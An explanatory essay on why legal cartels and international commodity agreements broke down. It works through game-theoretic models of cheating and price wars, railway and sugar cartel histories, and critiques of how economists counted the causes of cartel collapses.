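# Why legal cartels and commodity agreements broke down

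## How cartels and commodity agreements work

A cartel is an explicit agreement among producers to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. A commodity agreement is a similar arrangement made by treaty, in which governments agree to manage the price of a good such as coffee, tin or rubber. Its members usually include both exporting and importing countries. Most private cartels are now illegal, but the ban is fairly recent outside the United States, and firms signed such agreements openly for much of the twentieth century. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) lists more than twenty agreements and cartels in commodities other than oil before the Second World War, and a series of treaties after it. All the post-war treaties it reviews outside oil collapsed. The last of these, for natural rubber, collapsed in 1999, and governments have set up no new ones since.

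In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow surveyed the empirical studies and concluded that new producers, quarrels over shares and outside shocks ended more cartels than secret cheating did. Economists had long emphasized cheating, since each member of a cartel gains by secretly selling more than it promised, and in 1964 George Stigler argued that this temptation was the main reason agreements fall apart. The survey's conclusion raises the question of why agreements failed when members mostly kept their word, or could at least see when others had broken theirs.

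### What the members have to settle

A cartel's members must first choose a price, or a total output that will produce it, and then divide the reduced output among themselves. Every member gains from a larger joint profit, but a larger share for one leaves less for the others, so members can openly disagree over the division (a share dispute) even when nobody has cheated. They may also disagree over the price if their costs differ, because a low-cost producer usually does best at a lower price than a high-cost producer would choose. Levenstein and Suslow cite the American pasta industry of the 1930s, where costs differed so much between large and small firms that, by one historian's account, they could not agree even while federal law permitted them to.

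Members must then keep to what they agreed. Secret cheating means selling more than the agreed amount, or below the agreed price, and hiding it from the other members. Finally, a high price attracts outsiders, which are new or established producers not bound by the agreement. Costs change over time, and a demand shock (an unexpected change in how much buyers will take at a given price) can make last year's quotas wrong for every member at once, so the members have to bargain again.

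### An example with three producers

Suppose three producers each have a cost of 10 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. If they compete, each chooses the output that maximizes its profit given what the other two sell. A producer whose rivals sell R units in total earns a profit of (90 − R − q) × q by selling q units, which is largest when q is half of 90 − R. When all three do this, each sells 22.5 units.

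A cartel would instead maximise the joint profit, (90 − Q) × Q, where Q is total output. That gives a total of 45 units, or 15 for each of the three members. But a member that expects the other two to sell 15 each earns the most profit in the short run by selling 30.

| | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 22.5 | 32.5 | 506.25 |
| Cartel | 15 | 55 | 675 |
| One member cheats | 30 (cheat); 15 (others) | 40 | 900 (cheat); 450 (others) |

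Cheating therefore brings in an extra 225 for one period. If the other two members respond by abandoning the cartel for good, the cheat earns 506.25 instead of 675 in every later period, a loss of 168.75 each time. If d is the value a member places today on one unit of next period's profit, keeping the agreement pays when 168.75 × d/(1 − d) is at least 225. This requires d to be at least 0.571, so members cooperate only if they value next period's profit at about 57% or more of today's.

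This condition is usually easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of 75% per period, where a period is the time the other members need to notice the cheating and react. If they notice within a year, few solvent firms are that impatient. The condition becomes hard to meet when detection is slow or when a member doubts that the agreement will last. A member that thinks the cartel has less than an even chance of surviving to the next period will cheat however patient it is, because the future profits it puts at risk will probably vanish anyway. Cheating in the last months of an agreement may therefore be a result of its decline rather than the cause.

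In theory, a cartel is harder to sustain when it has more members. With ten producers instead of three, the same calculation raises the threshold from 57% to about 75%. In the textbook version that Levenstein and Suslow use, firms compete on price and a cheat briefly captures the whole market. If a permanent price war then wipes out all profit, the threshold is 67% for three firms and 90% for ten. However, one study of prosecuted American cartels found that 64% of those with more than ten members lasted six years or longer, compared with 52% of the smaller ones. Trade associations may be part of the reason, since they did much of the organising in cartels with many members.

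The example has so far assumed an equal split, which is the natural choice for three identical firms, but real producers are seldom identical and many other splits are possible. Each member's fallback, which is what it would earn with no agreement, is 506.25. A quota of 11.25 units at the cartel price earns the same amount, so any division of the 45 units that gives every member more than 11.25 leaves all three better off. These divisions make up the bargaining range. At one end of the range, a single producer has almost 22.5 units, about twice as much as each of the other two. All three would prefer any division in the range to no agreement, but each would rank the divisions differently.

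How quotas are divided also affects the temptation to cheat. If one member gets 12 units and the other two get 16.5 each, the small member earns 540, only 33.75 above its fallback, and could earn 812.25 by cheating for one period. It will keep the agreement only if it values next period's profit at 89% or more of today's. A member with a poor share loses little if the agreement collapses, so an apparent failure of discipline may have begun as a dispute over quotas.

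### The instruments

The most common way to limit supply in commodity markets has been to set quotas on how much each member may produce or export. A production quota limits a member's total output, while an export quota limits only what it ships abroad, so it can store the rest or sell it at home. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Commodity Agreements* (1975), a report to a Senate subcommittee, says that quotas often reward inefficient producers and hold back efficient ones, and that shifting quotas to the efficient producers had proved extremely difficult. It adds that quotas put producers under pressure to evade their limits and encourage producers outside the agreement to expand.

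Private firms often collude without setting quotas. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, read the records of 898 legal Finnish cartels registered between 1959 and 1990. In manufacturing, the most common type only divided the market, by territory or product, and often had just two members. Outside manufacturing, agreements that fixed only prices were the most common. Quota cartels were rarer. In manufacturing, their contracts had clauses on monitoring, fines, dispute settlement and supply from outside the cartel more often than those of price-only cartels did. The drafters seem to have expected that members would disagree over something as precise as a quota.

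Some cartels set up a joint sales agency, a single office that sells all the members' output and can therefore monitor and control it. Members no longer set their own prices, so they cannot secretly cut them. Seven of the nineteen industries in Levenstein and Suslow's sample of case studies had such an agency at some point, including potash, diamonds, cement and European steel. An agency can also dump a surplus in a distant market where it will not affect the cartel price, as Norwegian cement producers did with their exports.

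A compensation scheme is a looser arrangement in which members that sold more than their share compensate those that sold less. The makers of citric acid, who ran an illegal cartel from 1991 to 1995, compared sales at the end of each year, and a company that had exceeded its quota had to buy acid the following year from one that had fallen short. This corrects accidental overselling as well as cheating, since a firm may exceed its quota only because its customers had a good year.

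Governments have relied more on the buffer stock, a shared store of a commodity whose managers buy when the price is low and sell when it is high. The managers need money to keep the price above a floor and goods to keep it below a ceiling, and they can run short of either. When the 1972 cocoa agreement came into force in October 1973, prices were already above its ceiling, and they were still above it when the U.S. International Trade Commission reported two years later. The managers had collected more than $55 million from a levy on exports, but prices had never been low enough for them to buy, so they had no cocoa to sell.

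In agreements that combined buffer stocks with export quotas, members cut exports when the price neared the floor so that the buffer stock would not have to buy too much. This saved money, but the buffer stock then seldom held enough to defend the ceiling later. The U.S. International Trade Commission concluded in 1975 that buffer stocks had done better at holding floors than ceilings. That was ten years before the tin agreement failed to pay for the tin it was buying.

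Wheat had another arrangement, the multilateral contract. Importing countries promised to buy stated quantities at no less than a minimum price, exporting countries promised to supply stated quantities at no more than a maximum price, and the market set the price between those limits. Negotiators had to guess a sensible range years ahead, and a wrong guess meant that either consumers paid too much or producers received too little.

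### Firms and governments

Before the Second World War, most commodity agreements had only producers as members. The treaties that followed also included importers. According to the World Bank, their members produced on average about 65% of the world's output of the good, though only about 20% for wheat. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, followed the older pattern and admits only exporters.

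Commodity agreements often called on importing countries to help enforce export quotas, because exporters had an incentive to ship more than they were allowed and customs officers at the port of arrival were well placed to notice. Some importing governments also regarded a higher price as a form of aid to poor producing countries. But when importers joined, exporters had to bargain with them over the price as well as with each other over quotas. Both sides could favour a stable price and still disagree about its level, and the U.S. International Trade Commission judged a compromise very difficult to reach once the aim was to move income from buyers to sellers.

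Evidence about firms should be applied to governments with some care. Levenstein and Suslow exclude state-run cartels such as OPEC from their analysis because governments pursue political influence and economic stability as well as profit, and have other means of enforcement. But the separation is incomplete, because some of the older statistical samples they draw on include episodes in coffee and tin.

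### Legal, and enforceable

Members of an illegal cartel have to conceal it, so they write down as little as possible and cannot complain to anyone when a partner breaks its word. Members of a legal cartel can meet openly, draw up detailed terms, exchange sales figures and set penalties. But even a legal agreement may be unenforceable, so a court might not make a member pay the penalty.

Most international cartels between the wars could not enforce their agreements in court. Firms outside the United States generally assumed that they were signing "legal, but not enforceable contracts", as Levenstein and Suslow put it. *Cartel contract duration* (Suslow 2005) examines a sample of these formal contracts and also treats them as agreements that the members had to uphold themselves. Treaties between governments were much the same in practice, since an exporter that exceeded its quota had more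 to fear from the importing countries than from any court.

It was not always clear at the time whether courts would enforce a cartel's contract. Some cartels published their contracts, and a national court might have enforced them, according to Connor's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (2011). Austria had legally binding cartel agreements. In Finland, officials interviewed by Hyytinen and colleagues could remember only one lawsuit over a cartel contract, in the early 1980s. The plaintiff won damages, and the case helped bring about a 1988 law that voided the penalties in such contracts. A member that went to court thus risked losing the legal protection on which all the cartels relied. Some Finnish contracts sent disputes to private arbitration instead, but the proceedings were confidential, so nobody knows how often members used them.

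Legal but unenforceable agreements are the most useful for studying why cooperation ends. Their members had the full incentive to cheat, but they could talk and keep records without fear of prosecution, so the need for secrecy cannot explain any failure to agree.

### How long agreements lasted

In the samples that Levenstein and Suslow collected, the average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The highest average was for Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported. The lowest was for Suslow's interwar contracts, but it is an underestimate because it excludes cartels that the Second World War cut short. Including them raises the average to 8.3 years.

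Cartels varied widely in how long they lasted. Many collapsed within their first year, but between 12% and 37%, depending on the sample, lasted ten years or more. The diamond cartel organised by De Beers lasted a century before it first broke down. About 60% of new firms in the United States between 1963 and 1982 closed within five years, so the typical cartel was not unusually short-lived for a business venture.

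Researchers call one continuous period of cooperation an episode, and an industry may have several. European steelmakers kept an agreement for four years from 1926, for six months in 1930, for about two months in 1931, and for six years from 1933. This can be counted as a single cartel with interruptions or as three failures and a success. Not every ending was a failure. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* describes a copper cartel of 1918 and a tin pool of 1921 whose members set out to sell off wartime surpluses and disbanded after doing so.

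The post-war treaties stayed in force much longer, roughly 20 to 31 years from first signature to collapse, including several renewals. But a treaty could remain in force after it had stopped affecting the price. The coffee agreement in effect in 1975 had no quotas and no stock, and served mainly to collect statistics and give governments a place to negotiate the next agreement.

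## Secret cheating and how members policed it

An agreement that no court will enforce lasts only if the members enforce it themselves. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated this as a problem of information. He assumed that the firms in an industry would like to act together and earn what a monopolist would earn, and argued that they are held back because watching each other for secret cheating is expensive and never fully reliable. The theory is still central to merger policy in most countries, according to *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010).

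### Why cheating is hard to detect

A member that cheats by giving a large customer a discount has a reason to hide it, and the buyer often does too, because buyers learn that sellers withdraw discounts that become known. The seller can also disguise the discount by changing some other term of the sale. If rivals complain, it can deny everything or blame a disobedient subordinate. Buyers sometimes invent offers to see whether another seller will match them, so a report of cheating is weak evidence that it happened.

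A firm that gives many discounts will probably be caught. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any single discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and is almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler concluded that cheats would give discounts mainly to a few large buyers, and that cartels would hold their prices better when selling to small ones. He also expected cartels to work well when selling to governments that open sealed bids in public, and badly in construction, where the large buyers constantly change.

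When buyers are large, members mostly have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* compares the problem to a game of dice. With a fair die, a player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds will lose 20 or more about one time in twelve by bad luck. Losing 400 of 1,000 rounds would be almost impossible unless the die were loaded, but by then the player has lost a lot of money.

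Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before its rivals had grounds for suspicion. In one case, ten sellers serve 100 buyers, and each buyer has a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller. Rivals become suspicious when their losses follow a pattern that chance would produce about one time in ten. A cheat can then raise its sales by 5.4% with business taken from one rival, or by about 50% with business taken from all nine. If the nine rivals pool their figures, the limit falls to about 29%. A cheat can gain more without raising suspicion when each seller has few customers, and when many buyers are new and have no usual seller.

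Stigler wrote that discovered price cuts tend to disappear, because rivals match them if the cheat does not withdraw them. Where detection is slow and incomplete, the members have to set a price not much above the competitive one, or limit the agreement to the part of the market they can watch. Later summaries of his article make the consequences of detection more dramatic. Levenstein and Suslow, for example, describe his view as a cycle in which secret cheating sets off a price war and the members later try again.

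Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. In 1939 American steel buyers paid on average between 0.9% and 8.8% less than the list price, depending on the product, and discounts were largest where prices varied most from one buyer to another. Stigler took this to mean that poor information encourages price-cutting, but discounts given only to some buyers would increase both the average discount and the variation in prices anyway. One very large buyer refused to tell government investigators what it had paid, to protect its suppliers. Stigler judged his evidence fairly favourable to the theory but did not claim that it was strong support.

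### Price wars in which nobody has cheated

Secret cheating can lead to price wars, but Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars can also break out when no cartel member cheats. The prospect of such wars can be what deters members from cheating, so repeated price wars do not necessarily mean that a series of cartels failed.

In their model, each member knows its own output and the market price, but not the others' output or the state of demand. In the earlier example with three producers, a single cheat lowered the price from 55 to 40. The price would also fall to 40 if all three kept to their quotas but buyers would pay 15 less for any given quantity. Members who see only the price therefore cannot tell whether someone cheated or demand weakened.

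The members therefore agree in advance on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all start a price war, producing the competitive output for a fixed number of periods before returning to their quotas. A member considering overproducing must weigh its extra profit today against a higher chance of a price war. If the members have chosen the trigger price and the length of the war well, cheating is unprofitable and nobody cheats. Price wars still occur because demand sometimes falls far enough to push the price below the trigger.

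Members in this model know that the others have not cheated, because each can work out that cheating would have been unprofitable. When the price is low, they therefore conclude that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they did not respond to low prices. Once the war has begun, no member can gain by restricting its output alone.

Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices, where a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. If the three producers followed this pattern, they would cooperate about four-fifths of the time. Each would earn on average 135 a week more than under competition, compared with 168.75 more in an uninterrupted cartel. Setting off a war costs a member ten weeks of that average gain, or 1,350. Its gain from cheating is still 225, so it will not cheat if doing so raises the chance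 of a war by more than one in six.

Small-scale cheating is harder to deter. A member that sells one extra unit gains 29 and lowers the price by only 1, which hardly changes the chance of a price war. The members may therefore do best by producing somewhat more than a monopolist would. This reduces their profit in normal times but allows price wars to be rarer and shorter.

Green and Porter's model applies only to a stable industry whose members know each other's costs and compete through output alone. Green and Porter acknowledged that these assumptions severely limit its direct use. If members could observe each other's sales accurately, they would never need to fight a price war. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler had described the opposite problem, in which members can see the quantities sold but not the prices charged.

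### The temptation in a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, assumed instead that all members can see demand before they set their prices. In their model, the reward for cheating depends on demand today, while the punishment, a loss of future profits, depends on average future demand, so members are most tempted to cheat in a boom.

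Suppose three firms charge the monopoly price, and each earns 100 in a normal period and 200 in a boom. The two kinds of period are equally likely, and each firm values next period's profit at 70% of today's. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, which earns it an extra 200 in normal times and an extra 400 in a boom. If cheating ends the cartel for good, the cheat loses future profits worth 350 today, which is enough to deter cheating in normal times but not in a boom. The members can keep the agreement by lowering their boom price until each earns 140 instead of 200, because the gain from cheating in a boom and the loss from it are then both 280.

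An observer might mistake the low price for a price war, although no member has cheated or punished another. If the members can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price, they will compete in booms and collude the rest of the time.

Rotemberg and Saloner knew that most specialists associated price wars with recessions, but they offered contrary evidence from several industries, including cement, whose price tended to fall relative to other prices in good times. Levenstein and Suslow cite later work by Staiger and Wolak that partly supports the older view. In industries where capacity is expensive and often fully used, it finds that price wars are more likely when demand is weak.

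### Three claims about cheating

The claim that cheating was a cartel's problem can mean three things. Members may have cheated without further consequence because the others overlooked or corrected it. Cheating may have started a price war, after which the members went back to the agreement. Or it may have ended the agreement.

Complaints about secret discounts show that members cheated, or at least suspected each other, but they do not show that cheating ended the agreement, which may have ended years later for an unrelated reason. A price war does not prove that anyone cheated, since a fall in demand or an open quarrel over market shares can also start one. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that price wars often grow out of bargaining problems that arise when economic conditions change. They also note that researchers have struggled to tell whether a given price war was a punishment within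 a cartel or the end of it.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight between Chicago and the East Coast. It operated before the federal Sherman Act outlawed such agreements in 1890, so its members could meet and exchange figures openly. Its rates collapsed and recovered several times, and economists have disagreed about why.

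In *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), Paul MacAvoy blamed the price wars on cheating that the railways could not control and that eventually destroyed the cartel. Thomas Ulen, who in the 1970s collected extensive weekly data on the cartel, and Robert Porter thought the railways used the price wars to keep it going.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the railways' weekly prices and quantities from 1880 to 1886. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between collusion and competition. According to Green and Porter, his estimates correspond roughly to one ten-week price war a year. The railways repeatedly returned to collusion, so individual wars did not end the cartel.

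However, a switch in behaviour does not show what caused it. Prices would follow much the same pattern if members repeatedly cheated, fought and patched up their agreement. Green and Porter describe both MacAvoy's and Ulen's findings as consistent with their model, which suggests that the history alone could not settle the dispute. Rotemberg and Saloner argued that the same cartel supported their own theory, because its price wars came when demand was high. Ellison (1994) reexamined the data to compare the two theories and look for signs of secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter's theory.

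Ships on the Great Lakes also competed with the railways for grain, but only when the lakes were open. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks until the lakes reopened helped to explain when the railways cut their rates, as did unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added expected cycles in demand to Porter's model, using grain prices in Chicago and New York. Some of the low rates may therefore have been a response to outsiders or the season rather than to cheating or its punishment.

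The railways may also have been unusually poor candidates for a cartel. *The JEC Revisited* compares them with the express companies of the same period, whose cartel never broke down. The railways carried large debts, while the express companies were all creditors. A heavily indebted firm may care more about cash now than profits later, which would make it harder to deter from cheating. If so, MacAvoy could be right about the temptation to cheat, even if Porter is right that the cartel survived its price wars.

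### The sugar refiners' meetings

American sugar refiners formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, in the late 1920s. Surviving notes of its meetings are better evidence of what members believed about each other than prices and quantities are. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, studied how the refiners shared information. The Institute did not set prices or quotas, but its members agreed to announce their prices openly and give no secret concessions. They also standardised their terms of sale so that a hidden discount would be easier to recognise.

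The refiners met every week, partly to judge accusations of cheating. A refiner could explain a suspicious-looking sale, and the others could decide whether it had broken the rules or whether the rules needed to change. The meetings addressed the central difficulty in Green and Porter's model, which is that members cannot tell whether a price fell because somebody cheated. Members who could ask why a price fell did not have to treat every fall as cheating.

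Some refiners did cheat, and Genesove and Mullin found that the others mostly ignored the violation or matched it, and did not start a general price war. In a model that relies on severe punishment, such a mild response should have encouraged more cheating. Stigler's simpler argument, that a cheat loses its advantage once rivals match its discount, fits the case better. Cheating did not destroy the agreement, which ended after the Supreme Court ruled against the Institute's main practices in 1936. However, the notes can only cover cheating that somebody suspected, so a refiner that hid its discounts well would not appear in them.

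### What policing cost

In a 2013 article quoted in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013), Levenstein and Suslow write that "cheating rarely destroys cartels" and explain this by the effort members put into limiting the temptation. Members may therefore have strongly wanted to cheat even though cheating rarely ended agreements. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels invested in monitoring, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to each other or to a third party, and much preferred this to fighting price wars. In many cartels, executives set the policy while lower-level managers handled the continual checking and negotiation.

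Part of the cost of cheating was lower profits. Members who cannot detect cheating quickly have to accept a price closer to the competitive one. In the examples above, price wars cost the three producers a fifth of what they gained from colluding, and the firms in the boom gave up 60 of a possible 200. Neither cartel collapsed, so a study that counted only collapses would miss these losses.

Such counts also omit agreements that firms never made because they saw no way to police them, and probably miss many that fell apart within weeks. Stigler worried about the opposite bias, since conspiracies that hold together are less likely to be discovered. That should matter less for legal cartels, which had no need to hide. A better test of the temptation to cheat would compare how long agreements lasted in similar industries where members could and could not check each other's sales. If they lasted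 equally long in both, the temptation was probably weak.

Stigler thought that cartel members would gain nothing by secretly cutting prices if they fixed their market shares, inspected each other's output and used a compensation scheme to correct any departures from those shares. He called this the ideal method wherever inspection is cheap and effective, and noted that legal cartels widely used it. Illegal cartels find it riskier because it leaves traces in their records.

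But the remedy requires members to agree on shares and keep agreeing as conditions change. Assigning each buyer to one seller, which Stigler considered almost as effective against cheating, has the same drawback, since one firm's customers may triple their purchases while another's cut theirs by half. Green and colleagues explain that the theory of repeated games shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain the monopoly outcome, but not how they would settle on that outcome among the many they could sustain.

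## What the counts of collapses show

Several economists have studied the histories of dozens of cartels, assigned a cause to each collapse and counted how often each cause occurred. The claim that secret cheating ended few agreements rests mainly on Levenstein and Suslow's count for their 2006 survey. They identified fifty episodes of cooperation in nineteen industries with detailed case studies, including diamonds, potash, ocean shipping and American beer.

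Outsiders were the main cause of collapse in just over a third of the episodes, and share disputes in about a quarter. War accounted for 15% and legal action for a little over 10%. Secret cheating ended only three episodes, or 6%. The figures do not add up to 100% because some case studies gave no cause and some cartels were still operating when historians wrote about them.

The number of collapses also understates how widespread share disputes were. They affected almost every cartel in the sample, including those that ended for other reasons. Many of the historians, however, wrote that cheating had not been a problem.

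### One cause for each collapse

The count depends on rules for choosing a main cause when several problems arose together. Levenstein and Suslow attributed a collapse to outsiders if the members reacted to a newcomer with a price war or some other attack. They attributed the collapse to a share dispute if the members invited the newcomer to join but could not agree on its quota.

Suppose a fourth producer, also with a cost of 10 per unit, enters the market in the earlier example. The largest possible joint profit is still 2,025, so an equal split gives each producer 506.25 instead of 675. If all four compete, each sells 18 units and earns 324. The newcomer would therefore earn more than it would by competing if it had any quota above 7.2 units at the cartel price, but an equal share would be 11.25 units.

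The newcomer could set off a collapse in three ways, each counted under a different cause. If the three original members start a price war without making the newcomer an offer, the collapse counts as the work of an outsider. If they offer 8 units and the newcomer insists on 11, it counts as a share dispute. If they agree on 11 and one of the original members, unhappy with its smaller quota, secretly undercuts the rest until the agreement falls apart, a historian would probably call it cheating.

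The line between collapses caused by outsiders and those caused by share disputes is therefore partly a convention. Moving it would change the figure for each cause but not their combined share, about 60% of the episodes.

Wars can also obscure why a cartel collapsed. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave some regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in their regions. Levenstein and Suslow give this as an example of a war breaking up a cartel, but the temptation to break the agreement was part of the cause, because the war removed the threat that had kept Dow from doing so.

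The count may understate cheating as a cause of collapse because historians treated price wars differently. In bromine and tea, historians treated a price war over the terms of the agreement as the end of an episode. Others assumed that a cartel continued through its price wars, as it does in Green and Porter's model. A price war over shares was therefore more likely to count as a collapse than one over suspected cheating. American brewing appears in the survey as a single nine-year episode, even though the brewers had a price war in each of the three years in which they tried to collude.

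The number of collapses attributed to cheating also depends on which historian one follows. The sample includes three episodes from the railways of the American Midwest, whose price wars MacAvoy and Ulen explained differently. The survey's sources for this case include Ulen, Porter and several later economists, but not MacAvoy, although the text discusses his view. Levenstein and Suslow write that each of the northern railway pools ended through new competition or secret cheating, but they don't say which cause ended which pool. Their table of causes is arranged by industry, so readers cannot tell which three episodes they attributed to cheating. If none of those three came from these railways, accepting MacAvoy's view that cheating destroyed the cartel would double the number attributed to cheating, to six.

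The numbers are so small that classifying a few cases differently could change the result. If five of the dozen or so share disputes were really cases of cheating, the two causes would be about equally common.

### Four older samples

The survey also reprints results from four older samples of international cartels. Two come from Paul Eckbo's *The Future of World Oil* (1976), one from James Griffin's *Previous Cartel Experience* (1989), and one from Suslow's 2005 study of interwar contracts.

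| Sample | Period | Episodes | Cheating and disagreement | Outsiders and substitutes | Outside shocks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 1819–1964 | 23 | 43.5% | 26.1% | 30.4% | – |
| Eckbo, second sample | 1819–1964 | 29 | 58.6% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Griffin | 1888–1984 | 54 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | included in shocks |
| Suslow | 1920–1939 | 71 | 23.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% | 18.3% |

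Substitutes are goods that buyers switch to when the cartel's price is high. Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because he listed several causes for some cartels.

All four samples put cheating and open disagreement in the same category, so they cannot show which was more common. In the 2006 count, cheating and share disputes together ended about 31% of the episodes. This is within the range of the older samples, so the amount of conflict Levenstein and Suslow found among members was not unusually low. Their new claim was that most of this conflict was open disagreement, which the older samples can neither confirm nor refute.

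Much of the variation between the samples comes from wars and prosecutions. In Suslow's sample, outside shocks, mostly the Second World War, ended 30 cartels, and antitrust indictments ended another 13. Cheating or disagreement ended 17 of the remaining 28, or 61%. The share is 63% in Eckbo's first sample when shocks are left out, and 59% in his second, which has no figure for shocks. The same calculation for the 2006 count gives a little under half. Outsiders thus appear more important in the case studies than in these older samples, perhaps because it is easier to trace a quarrel back to the newcomer that started it in a detailed history.

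The coding rules also differed. Eckbo first classified each collapse as political or market-related, then asked whether the market-related ones came from outside the cartel. He counted those that did not as internal conflict. He had data on seventeen characteristics of each cartel in his first sample but only five in his second, and he found more internal conflict in the second. This may be because he counted collapses as internal conflict by default when he knew little about them, but the two samples also covered different cartels, so the difference may be real.

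Griffin's category of outside causes included cartel reorganisations as well as wars, prosecutions and other government actions. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that some of these reorganisations were really disputes over market shares. If so, cheating and disagreement caused more than the third of collapses that Griffin attributed to them.

Suslow counted a new cartel whenever the members rewrote their contract because an important firm had left or joined. A cartel that admitted an outsider could therefore be recorded as one cartel ending and another beginning. In the 2006 case studies, the same event counted as a sign that the cartel had coped with the outsider.

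### Convicted cartels since 1990

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted of collusion since 1990. About 40% were in chemicals, and the average cartel lasted 8.1 years.

| Main cause of the breakup | Cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 |
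| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other antitrust action, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| Application for amnesty by a member | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Growth of outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Under amnesty, the first member to confess escapes some or all of its punishment. Including the amnesty cases, antitrust action ended 66 of the 81 cartels, or about 80%.

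Cheating was the main cause of collapse for 7% of the cartels, compared with 6% in the 2006 survey. The similarity is misleading because when the authorities end four out of five cartels, all other causes together can end only one in five, however strong the temptation to cheat. Among the thirteen cartels that collapsed for a known reason without antitrust action, cheating ended six, or 46%. The 2006 survey's figure for cheating rises only to about 9% when war, legal action and unknown causes are left out.

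This large difference counts against the claim that cheating rarely ends cartels. The difference may exist because cheating is more dangerous to illegal cartels, whose members cannot check on each other as openly. In that case, the finding for legal cartels could still be right.

The coding may also explain part of it. The table for the 81 cartels has no category for share disputes, so a cartel whose members quarrelled over shares had to be listed under another category. Levenstein and Suslow give the aluminium phosphide cartel, which lasted eleven months, as an example of cheating, because one producer charged far less than the agreed price. In their 2006 survey, however, they had written that a major producer refused to cooperate in raising prices, which is open refusal rather than secret cheating. Without this case, cheating would account for five of the thirteen collapses, or 38%.

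The share attributed to cheating could be higher if some cases were judged differently. Members of the vitamin B2 cartel also cheated, for example, but Levenstein and Suslow attributed its end to growing exports from China. With only thirteen cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 75%, even if they were a random sample. They are probably not typical either, because these cartels had already broken up when the authorities intervened and still left enough evidence for a conviction.

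### What an application for amnesty conceals

The seventeen amnesty cases are hard to classify because a firm may confess for many reasons. *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier version of the study with 72 cartels, argues that a firm that has decided to break with its cartel will usually apply for amnesty at the same time. Its departure would end the cartel anyway, so it may as well avoid the fine. In that case, the cartel collapses because a member decided to leave, and the authorities only complete the process.

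If the amnesty cases count as collapses from within, cheating was the main cause of 6 of the 30 collapses, or 20%. But some of the amnesty applicants may have been cheating before they confessed. If all 17 were, the share would be 23 of 30, or 77%. Neither extreme is likely, but the table alone is not enough to narrow the range.

The details of some cases suggest that many members confessed for other reasons. In February 2005, the makers of paraffin wax met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency the following month. Levenstein and Suslow write that bargaining problems had undermined this cartel. In a laminated tube cartel, one member left and applied for amnesty because of a dispute over the division of the market. It wanted to sell in the United States, which the agreement did not allow.

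Competition from outside a cartel could also lead a member to confess. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine, a feed additive, and methylglucamine, a chemical. When it was in trouble over a third cartel, in vitamins, it gave the authorities evidence about methionine but said nothing about methylglucamine. The methionine cartel had little effect on prices by then because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. The methylglucamine cartel faced no such competition, since its two members supplied the whole world market.

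Such cases show that the authorities often ended cartels that were already in trouble, but there are too few cases to reassign all seventeen. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, collected a larger sample of 524 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, but they had no information about why those cartels broke up.

### Which cartels historians study

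Levenstein and Suslow chose the nineteen industries in their 2006 survey for the quality and type of the research on them, and they state that the sample is not random. Half of the fifty episodes, including eight from potash, come from five industries: potash, bromine, sugar, European steel, and the railways that carried oil. Levenstein's research was the only source for bromine and one of three for potash, so her judgement strongly influenced the data on the twelve episodes from those two industries. Her knowledge of the records is an advantage, but another historian might have classified some of the collapses differently.

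If the fifty episodes were a random sample, three cases of cheating would be consistent with a true rate of between about 1% and 17%. Even 17% is well below the quarter that Levenstein and Suslow attributed to share disputes. The range should be wider, because episodes in the same industry often involved the same firms and similar problems. Still, how the cases entered the sample is a bigger concern than chance error from its small size.

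Historians tend to choose cartels with a long or eventful history. The average episode in the case studies lasted fourteen years, compared with roughly four to ten in the larger samples. A few very long-lived cartels raise this average, and the median was six. Members of a cartel that lasts for decades must have kept cheating under control, so a sample with many such cartels will make cheating look less dangerous than it is.

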